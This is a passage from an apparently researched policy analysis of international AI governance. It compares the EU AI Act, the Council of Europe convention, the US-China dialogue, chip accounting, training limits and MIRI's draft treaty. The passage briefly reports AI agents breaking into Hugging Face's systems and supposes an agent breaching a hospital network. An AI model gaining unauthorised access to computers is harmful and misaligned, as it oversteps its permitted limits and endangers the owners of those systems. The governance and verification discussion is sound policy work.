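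| EU AI Act | 27 | Any that offer their models in the EU | Testing, incident reports and official evaluations (step 3 and part of step 4) | The European Commission | Binding, with fines |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | American only if the United States ratifies; no Chinese | Assess risks and report on implementation (step 2) | A conference of the parties | Binding once in force |
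| AI summit declarations | 28 and the EU in 2023; nearly 90 in 2026 | Nearly all in 2023 and 2026 | Shared principles (step 1) | None | Voluntary |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 193 | Nearly all | None (step 1 at most) | None | Advisory |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research once a year without prescribing policy, and their mandate excludes military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A majority could override the American objection because the panel has no power to require anything of the United States.

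At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies separately promised to publish safety policies. The Paris statement of 2025 imposed no duties, and about 60 governments and organisations signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Nearly 90, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration of 2026, which focused on spreading AI's benefits and committed nobody to act. The summits became much broader without losing much depth, because their first declaration imposed no duties either.

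The two small groups of wealthy states have not gone much further. The G7 agreed on a voluntary code for AI developers in 2023. Since 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has collected companies' reports on how they apply the code, which it publishes without verifying. The network of government testing institutes, which dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025, runs joint exercises to improve testing methods. Some of its members test frontier models before release, but under their own arrangements with companies, and the network gives them no right of access.

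### How the Council of Europe's convention became lighter

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its convention on AI is the clearest example of governments trading depth for participation, because both early and final texts are public. It is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), although it contains no duties aimed at general-purpose models.

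In June 2022, the chair of the negotiations proposed a first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022). The table compares it with the final text from the Council of Europe (2024).

| Subject | Draft of June 2022 | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Same scope as for public bodies | Full duties only when they act for a public body; otherwise each party chooses how to address the risks |
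| National security | No general exemption, although states could restrict some individual rights | Parties need not apply the convention |
| National defence | Outside the convention | Outside the convention |
| Research | Inside the convention | Outside it until a system is available for use, unless tests could affect rights or democracy |
| Banned uses | A list that included social scoring and some uses of biometrics by public authorities | No list; states may impose their own bans |

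The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. A January 2023 draft still covered them, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*. A year later the talks stalled. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies.

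The United States took part only as an observer and had no vote, so its influence came from the value others placed on its signature. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, found that the European Commission and many EU governments preferred broad participation to an ambitious text that few states outside Europe would adopt. They could compromise because the EU's own AI law would bind them anyway.

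By then the EU and the United States were closer than the threats suggested. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. Either version would let a government exempt its companies, but the EU's would require it to do so openly. Negotiators adopted the American approach but required each party to declare how it will deal with private companies. Compared with the EU's proposal, they dropped coverage by default and made exempting companies somewhat less embarrassing. The change from the 2022 draft was much larger, because that draft would have covered companies without giving states a choice.

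This part of the treaty resembles the separate commitments that Gilligan favours. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI law, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The American position therefore did not force Norway or the EU to do less. But each party chooses its own level without bargaining, as under the Paris Agreement. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the special treatment of companies "a significant loophole".

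Hoxtell reports that the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because this would make it hard for states that disregard human rights, such as China, to join. EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from their own AI law and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way. The EU thus wanted more depth than the United States on companies but less on national security. The voting models, which place states on a single line from most willing to most reluctant, would misdescribe both.

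The compromise has so far brought few of the benefits meant to justify it. Before the text was public, Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, doubted that the concessions would help because he could not see the US Senate ratifying a major new human rights treaty. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. The convention was still not in force in late October 2026. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and only the EU, which is not a member, had ratified it.

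Lighter duties have not attracted many states from other regions either. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the drafting. Only one of the five, Uruguay, had signed by October 2026.

### The United States and China agree to talk

Small membership is not enough to make an agreement deep. The agreement between the United States and China is not the deepest in the table, even though the two countries together have most of the world's AI computing power and nearly all frontier developers, and no third government can block them. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it would meet by November. The American name for the dialogue uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

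ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ little apart from the name. In both, the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share.

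Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Under an arrangement this loose, the American government could decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, and China could not inspect the company's records to check the American account. The channel might still be valuable, because an early warning could stop China from mistaking an accident for an attack. Both governments would have a reason to use it, so it may work without much enforcement.

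Even this would take some preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, as nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models reportedly did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

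In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Comparing testing methods would be useful, but a duty to test would be a much deeper commitment, and letting the other side's experts run the tests would be deeper still.

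Rivalry is the most likely reason the two governments have not made a deeper agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most their relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Reducing the number of members cannot solve that problem, though adding more would not make it much worse.

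### The European Union as the deep case

The EU AI Act is the only arrangement in the table with intrusive obligations already in force. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers apply from August 2026.

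The 27 states accepted far more than two did, but they negotiated as members of the EU, so this is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks. Their governments had already agreed to make most laws for the single market by majority vote and to accept the rulings of a common court. The Commission has investigated and fined companies under competition law since the 1960s. A government that disliked the AI Act could not leave it without leaving the Union.

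The Act also places a relatively small burden on most member states. The developers with the most to lose are mainly American, and they accept the rules to sell to European customers. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which all had AI companies to protect, argued for self-regulation of the underlying models instead of binding duties. All 27 governments eventually approved the Act. Reluctant governments may have been less inclined to hold out because the others could outvote them.

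Access to the European market is an excludable benefit, like access to the markets of Nordhaus's climate club. The EU can therefore regulate companies whose governments have not agreed to anything, and the Act covers many more frontier developers than are based in Europe. But a company can avoid the duties by keeping a model out of the European market, and the Act exempts military and national security uses. The Act may also change behaviour less than one would expect from its text, because several leading developers were already testing their models before release.

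### Whether the number of parties explains the difference

The seven arrangements do not show a clear trade-off. Leaving out the EU, the three with the fewest parties have an average depth of 1.7 steps, and the three with the most have an average of 1.3. If the American-Chinese channel counts only as a joint statement until somebody uses it, both averages are 1.3, so the difference depends on how we score one announcement. Depth also hardly varies outside the EU, so there is little variation for the number of parties to explain.

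The cases are not independent either. The United States objected to the Paris statement, the UN panel and the convention's duties on companies, so these are partly repeated observations of one government. Its position also changed after the presidency changed in 2025, although the number of parties stayed the same. Some of the arrangements were never meant to be deep. The General Assembly designed its panel to summarise science, and nobody knows what binding rules the same states would have accepted if they had tried to write them.

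The convention provides better evidence of cause, because Hoxtell's interviews and the successive drafts link a specific concession to specific states. But the 2022 draft is weak evidence of what a smaller group would have signed, because it was the chair's opening proposal and no group of states had accepted it.

Comparing the convention with the AI Act is more useful, because the same 27 governments worked on both during the same years. They imposed binding duties on companies in the Act but agreed to make equivalent duties optional in the convention. The need to win over the United States and its allies probably explains much of that difference, although the EU's stronger institutions also made binding duties easier to adopt. Neither factor explains the national security exemption, because EU governments insisted on it in both texts.

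## Whether a small group could accept intrusive AI obligations

Two kinds of small group could found an AI agreement. One is a group of allies, such as the United States, Britain and Japan, or middle powers without the United States. The other is the main AI powers, which must include both the United States and China. Allies already trust one another to some extent, but any group of them excludes the United States, China or both. The United States and China account for most AI activity, but they are rivals with a great deal to hide from each other.

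### Allies and rivals as founders

The United States leads an alliance on AI supply chains. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the ten countries will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. Promises to protect members from outsiders are much easier to agree on than promises to let one another inspect their AI work. China responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, so a pact among allies could make an agreement with China harder to reach.

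Allies can also agree without the United States. Leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission have signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway organised. They want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. But few of the signatories have frontier developers, so most of the burden would fall on companies in other countries. ECFR's *Capability club* reports that the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and the rest of the world 13. A group of every country except those two would have produced only about 15% of that year's cutting-edge models.

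The United States and China have so far promised each other little. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

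Keeping a treaty small does not remove the disagreement between these two governments. By Tsebelis's reasoning, leaving out a country such as Canada would save some time but bring them no closer together, because Canada would probably want AI rules somewhere between theirs. Fifteen allies could easily accept more intrusive obligations than two rivals would.

### When rivals would hold back

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China would both be better off cooperating than racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It describes their situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing no matter what the other does.

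An invented example shows the difference between the two. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 10, winning a race at 16, losing one at 0 and a catastrophe at −20. Without a catastrophe, a state has a 90% chance of winning if it races alone and a 50% chance if another state races too.

| What the states do | Value to one state if racing brings a 10% risk of catastrophe | Value if the risk is 20% |
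|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| Both race | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Only the other races | −0.6 | −2.7 |

At a 10% risk, each state gains by racing even if the other holds back. At 20%, each state will hold back if it expects the other to, but race if it expects the other to race. The change comes at about 13%. Whether two rivals can reach an agreement may therefore depend as much on how dangerous their leaders think AI is as on how the treaty is written.

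Inspection can help by reducing a cheat's head start. If early detection lowered the cheat's chance of winning from 90% to 75%, racing alone would be worth 8.8 at the lower risk, and restraint would again be the better choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar model of two blocs and judges agreements by how little a defector would gain. It warns that inspection alone might not be enough, because each side would keep its chips and could suddenly return them to forbidden training. If governments thought this likely, an inspection-only agreement could become unstable.

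These models give more reason for hope than the theory of free-riding does, because they assume an uncontrolled race would seriously endanger the state that wins it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But governments disagree about how large the danger is, and in the example, a government that puts it at 5% would have good reason to race.

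### Five duties compared

Reporting is the lightest of the five duties, and the terms can differ between countries because a state without frontier developers has little to report. Members can keep warnings to themselves, though users everywhere benefit when a company fixes a fault. Some reports would reveal security flaws that a rival could exploit. A government's omissions are also hard to prove, although victims and whistleblowers may expose them. Rivals have been slow to set up even this kind of reporting. In mid-November VOA reported that the incident channel the United States and China had discussed in September was not yet working and communication still relied on direct contact between senior officials.

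Countries need a shared minimum standard for testing models before release, because a country with very weak tests could give its developers an advantage. Above that minimum, methods can vary. After a meeting on AI security that France hosted in November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Large markets can also require tests from foreign developers, so the developers' own governments do not all have to join. Countries outside the agreement benefit if they use the same models.

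Test results may reveal what a model can do in cyberattacks or weapons research, and allies are more likely than rivals to share such information. Britain and Norway, for example, plan to share their methods for testing AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Evaluators with access to a model can confirm that the tests took place. They cannot as easily confirm that the model will behave the same way in use, or that the company is selling exactly the version it submitted. Testing before release also does not address harm that models cause during development.

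Resident evaluators would catch more of those cases, but they would also see unreleased models and the methods used to train them. The American government might accept a British expert inside an American company, but it would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese one. Experts from a third country might be a compromise, though each side would worry about who they really worked for. Rivals would probably insist on comparable access to each other's companies. Evaluators can monitor the company they work in fairly well but may know nothing about a secret project elsewhere, so every state with frontier developers would need to take part. States outside the agreement would benefit from the safer models without having to admit evaluators.

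Counting the chips in a data centre is fairly practical, but checking how they are used is much harder. New chips are easier to track because a few companies control much of the supply chain. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, notes that American companies design most of the AI chips that TSMC makes, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory these chips need. Inspectors could compare these companies' sales with what governments declare.

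Chips already in use are harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with a detailed commentary, suggests combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to tell what the chips are doing. Devices that could report this remotely are at an early stage. Inspection could expose military work and customers' data as well as the size and location of a country's computing power.

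A limit on training has to be the same for all states that could exceed it, or a state with a higher limit would pull ahead. States outside the agreement also benefit, because they face less danger from the leading models and have time to catch up. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors would probably detect them if they knew where the chips were. It would be much harder for them to detect small experiments or new ideas that let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

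The judgments in this table are rough, especially on verification, because no government has yet tried most of these methods at scale.

| Duty | Must it be the same for all? | Do outsiders benefit? | Secrets exposed | Can current methods verify it? | States that must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | No | Partly; members can keep warnings to themselves | Failures and security flaws | Poorly, because omissions are hard to prove | Those with frontier developers |
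| Testing before release | Only a shared minimum | Yes, if they use the same models | Dangerous abilities | Mostly, for released models | Developers' home states or large markets |
| Resident evaluators | Comparable access between rivals | Yes | Unreleased models and training methods | Well inside a company, poorly elsewhere | Those with frontier developers |
| Data-centre inspection and chip accounting | Yes, for states with many chips | Yes, but members can deny them chips | Size, location and use of computing power | New chips fairly well; hidden chips and actual use less well | The United States, China, chip-making states and hosts of large data centres |
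| Limits on training | Yes, for states able to exceed them | Yes, and they can catch up | Training code and data | Large runs probably; small or secret work poorly | The United States and China first, then any state with enough chips |

The two kinds of small group suit different obligations. Allies could probably agree on testing and resident evaluators, since they already share some sensitive information. The United States and China might find it easier to count each other's chips than to admit each other's experts to their companies, so they could move from reporting to chip accounting without accepting resident evaluators. A limit on training is harder to agree on, because inspectors need to see some of what the chips are doing.

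Inspectors could protect some secrets by reviewing code at the data centre without taking copies, much as weapons inspectors let governments cover sensitive equipment. But an expert who has read a rival's training code can remember the useful parts.

### How quickly outsiders could catch up

An agreement to halt frontier training could shift progress to states outside it, a form of leakage. The damage depends on how far behind those states start and how fast they advance. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

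Suppose outsiders trail the members by four months and keep their earlier pace during a twelve-month halt in which the members make no progress. The outsiders would draw level after about four months and end the halt eight months ahead. If chip controls slowed the outsiders, the result would change considerably.

| Outsiders' pace compared with before | When they draw level | Their position after twelve months |
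|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Month 4 | 8 months ahead |
| Half | Month 8 | 2 months ahead |
| One third | Month 12 | Level |
| One quarter | After the halt ends | 1 month behind |

The controls would have to reduce the outsiders' pace to less than a third to keep them behind for the whole year. This might be possible with a country that depends on imported chips, but it would be much harder with one that makes its own or already has a large stock.

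Four months may be too short an estimate. The average gap was also 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Open models from the Chinese company Moonshot improved by 6 points between November 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, an outsider would need about seven months to gain 8 points and would be about five months ahead by the end of the year. These scores have wide margins of error, and the lag depends on the task. On a furniture assembly test, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind.

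The figures also compare open models with closed ones, not countries. The two comparisons overlap because the leading open models in Epoch AI's data are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. The example therefore applies best to a halt by the United States and its allies that China does not join. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States halted, China's best developer would need about six months to catch up.

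If China also halted, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to reach the same level. With a 24-month lag, outsiders who kept their pace would still be a year behind when a twelve-month halt ended. This is a strong argument for including China, but the estimate may be optimistic. Outsiders could download the best Chinese models released before the halt and try to improve them instead of starting from their own weaker ones, though they would still need skilled researchers and enough chips. The ECFR estimates that the United States and China have around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. In Epoch AI's October estimate, everyone else has about 18% of AI computing power.

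Some leakage would come from the members themselves. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that researchers would move abroad, and that companies would secretly run projects in countries without inspectors. It also expects companies in member states to lobby against the agreement if foreign competitors can undercut them. But outsiders who learn from the leaders' newest models would have no new ones to learn from during a halt, so they might slow down even without chip controls.

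### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

The MIRI draft takes the idea of a binding core furthest. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with methods like today's could lead to human extinction. They propose stopping its development until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think might take decades. Many experts consider the danger smaller, but some of the draft's methods could also work in a less ambitious treaty.

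Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council and could add other powerful states. Every decision would need the consent of all council members, and each could veto the work of a technical body that ran the inspections. Other countries could join the treaty without getting a seat. The design is meant to combine broad membership with very few vetoes, which should make strict rules easier to agree on than if every treaty member had to consent.

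The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses in training. The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would not be inspected. The limits are strict by present standards, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twenty times as many operations as the draft would allow.

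The draft would also forbid anyone to keep computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. In late 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 chips would take about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, and coordinating a larger run across small hidden sites would be difficult.

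That safeguard would weaken as research progressed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations two years later with about a ninth as many, which would take the same 16 chips a little over five months. The draft therefore also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine the inspections. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think the task is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

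The ban on research is the hardest part of the draft to verify, because researchers can share ideas in private conversation, while chips need buildings and power supplies. The ban would also let governments decide which scientific questions people may study, and they could abuse that power.

Although a veto can protect a strict rule once it is in place, it also lets either founder block the changes needed to keep the rule strict. If training becomes more efficient every year, a fixed limit gradually permits more capable models. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval.

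The draft gives outsiders strong reasons to join. Members would deny them advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members could ban AI services from non-member countries and offer newcomers access to shared computing power for approved uses. Any country, member or not, that came close to building superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and eventually the seizure or destruction of its hardware. A state that left would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large data centres.

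Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect nearly all states to join once the United States and China lead the way. Those two could put a lot of pressure on others, but one of the team's own examples is North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can survive a few such failures, but their draft agreement is based on the view that even one superintelligence could be fatal. Threats to destroy a country's data centres could also start a war, particularly if that country had nuclear weapons.

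MIRI accepts that governments currently lack the political will for the treaty it drafted. Recent statements by the US and Chinese governments also suggest this. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The United States is also using chip controls to stay ahead of China, and under the MIRI draft it would have to share control of the chip supply with China and give up its lead.

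### What middle powers could do without them

Middle powers have less to give up, but they have less control over frontier training. Their influence comes mainly from their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr under which countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their markets only to companies that tested their models before release and accepted independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and keep a common record of incidents. The plan resembles the EU's AI Act, but a developer that avoided the rules would lose access to a larger combined market.

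Earlier proposals would apply pressure to governments as well as companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether states enforced its standards. To keep their certificates, states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China took part, other countries would have a strong reason to join, but without those two, the members might lose more from the restrictions than the outsiders did.

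Governments have not yet gone this far. The Paris Call for AI Security, launched in November 2026, supports independent evaluations and asks developers to plan how they would shut down a dangerous model. Libnanews reports that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties. President Macron has suggested making market access depend on accepting the call's principles. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

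The Finnish and Norwegian initiative has also grown. Leaders from 31 countries joined a later online meeting, and Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that their experts will now discuss possible international mechanisms. Britain did not sign the original statement, though it did take part in the Paris meeting. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes Britain's absence from the signatories as notable because it has one of the leading testing institutes.

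Like the AI Act, such market rules would not cover models that a government builds for its armed forces or that a company keeps for its own use. To regulate those models, middle powers would need to control something the developers cannot do without.

A few countries have leverage over the United States because they make chips or the equipment to produce them. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses how they might threaten to sell to China instead of the United States unless they received access to American frontier AI. They might later demand a way to switch off American data centres. Forethought describes the sales threat as far outside what is politically acceptable today. These countries could in principle use the same leverage to demand inspections, but many of them rely on the United States for their defence and would risk a great deal by doing so.

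Some middle powers may prefer to compete. Under the ECFR proposal, the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and others would pool their resources and develop advanced AI themselves. This could make them less dependent on the two leading powers. But if it succeeded, more states would have frontier developers. An agreement on training limits would then need more members, and more of them would have something to lose from those limits.

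### The case for a universal body

A small group of states cannot see everything outside its borders. A body that included nearly all states could receive reports of smuggled chips, unusual electricity use or a harmful incident from almost anywhere. It could also give whistleblowers more places to go. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that every country outside an agreement adds to the cost of monitoring, especially in the early years, when few members share the work. That cost may be hardest for small countries to bear.

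Wide membership also leaves fewer havens for a developer who wants to train a forbidden model. The developer needs only one country to host its data centre. If 150 states have agreed to refuse, about 40 remain, and one of them may welcome the investment. Members of a small agreement would have to watch every country outside it. But this advantage of wide membership depends on states enforcing their promises, and a member with no inspectors of its own could also be a haven.

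Consent is the other large advantage of a broader agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a university in Germany might need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train a medium-sized model, though Germany would have no vote on the limits. Many governments would see this as two powerful countries protecting their lead. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned at a summit in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies. According to dpa-AFX, he also called on all member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks.

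A universal body could impose different duties on different states. It could require states without frontier AI to report large chip purchases, admit inspectors if they host a large data centre, and refuse to shelter forbidden projects. States with frontier developers would also accept evaluators and training limits. Most countries would have little to change at first, so their membership need not weaken the leading states' commitments to one another. Poorer countries could receive computing power or technical help in return for joining, and the ozone treaty suggests that such help can bring in many members.

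The statement from Finland and Norway calls on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. Verification would require the two states with the most to inspect to admit inspectors. Without the United States, an institution that almost every other government joined could still set standards and collect warnings, but its inspectors would have no right to enter the data centres that hold most of the world's AI computing power.

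## Whether an AI agreement could start small and grow in time

An agreement that leaves out the United States or China would have to grow before it could control much frontier AI. Even a pact between those two would eventually need the states that make chips or host large data centres. The sequential approach that Downs and colleagues recommend would suit AI only if the founders were clearly more willing to cooperate than other states, outsiders became more willing fairly predictably, and the founders had time to wait for them. Government positions in 2025 and 2026 give only weak support for the first two conditions, and AI may be changing too fast for the founders to wait.

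### Willing founders and important ones

The European Community's founders included France, West Germany and Italy, so its most willing members were also large economies. The governments most willing to join an AI agreement tend to be the least important to its success. Those that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call want independent testing, but few of them have frontier AI developers.

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and is among the countries most reluctant to restrict AI. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen two months later, he opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI, although Interfax-Ukraine reports that he also spoke of "bad elements"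 that needed careful management.

China sounds more willing. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua that President Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks together. But a country that is behind gains when the leading country slows down, and Xi's words did not commit China to anything specific. A better test would be whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

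### Whether governments are moving towards restraint

More governments have shown interest in the Finnish and Norwegian call since its launch. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and expect to meet again in December, so they have regular chances to agree on more. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggests in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides may want to start with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust.

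The movement has not been steady, however. The United States signed the AI summit declarations of 2023 and 2026 but refused to sign the one in 2025, shortly after a new president took office. The next election could move American policy in either direction, and founders can't plan admissions around such changes.

Incidents and rising capability may also push governments in opposite directions. In the earlier example of two rival states, where winning the race was worth 16, a state did better by racing alone at a 10% risk of catastrophe but not at 20%. An incident that raised leaders' estimate of the risk from 10% to 20% could therefore make restraint possible. But more capable AI also makes winning more valuable. If the value of winning rose to 24 and the risk rose to 20%, racing alone would be worth about 13.3, more than the 10 from mutual restraint. Restraint would then be the better choice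 only if the risk exceeded about 28%.

Events in 2026 fit both possibilities. The United States and China announced their incident channel about two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation. The break-in probably helped, although the two presidents were meeting anyway. But the United States tightened its chip controls in November, and the break-in also demonstrated an ability that armed forces might want. Incidents have so far led to talks and warning channels, not to limits on development. A disaster that killed many people might have a different effect.

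### How much AI could change while members join

Starting in 1958, the European Community took 28 years to grow from six members to twelve. AI has been changing much faster. METR, a research non-profit, tests which software tasks AI models can complete and measures each task by how long a human expert would need. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), METR's data imply that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included.

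The number of doublings is the length of the expansion in months divided by the doubling time. The table also includes an eight-month doubling time, in case progress slows to about half its recent pace.

| Doubling time | Expansion over two years | Expansion over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 doublings, or 64 times longer tasks | 30 doublings, or about 1.1 billion times |
| 4.2 months | 5.7 doublings, or about 53 times | 28.6 doublings, or about 400 million times |
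| 8 months | 3 doublings, or 8 times | 15 doublings, or about 33,000 times |

Suppose models could reliably complete tasks that take a person one hour when the agreement began. If that length doubled every four months, they would manage 64-hour tasks, or about eight working days of work, after two years. After ten years, they would manage tasks that would take one person more than 500,000 years. Nobody could test such a claim, which is a good reason not to treat the ten-year figures as forecasts.

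AISI says that its fitted curves are neither predictions nor fixed laws. Its estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over ten years, that revision alone would change the result by a factor of about 1,500. Only six of AISI's cybersecurity tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so these tests can't measure the limit of its abilities. METR uses different tasks, but both trends cover less than two years. Progress could slow if developers run short of money, chips or electricity, or speed up if AI does more of the research. The length of the tasks an AI can complete is also not a direct measure of how dangerous it is.

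The two-year figures are more plausible, and even the slowest of them would be a large change. But an AI agreement might not need decades to grow, because admitting one or two states with many chips would matter more than doubling its membership. The Montreal Protocol also covered most of the relevant consumption from the start.

How long the founders can wait for others to join depends on what they have promised. If they promised to test models before release, they could probably wait for years, since they can require the same tests of foreign models sold in their markets. If they promised to stop training, outsiders could overtake them within months unless the founders deny them chips.

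Fast progress also weakens the voting rule that protects the founders' standard in the sequential model, because a fixed limit on computing power becomes laxer as training gets more efficient, even if nobody votes to change it. The founders could instead schedule a yearly reduction in the limit that goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, much as the Montreal Protocol did with its halving of CFCs, though they would still have to guess the right rate.

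### Certifying countries and restricting trade with the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted and could enforce minimum standards for civilian AI. Certified countries would refuse imports made with uncertified countries' AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

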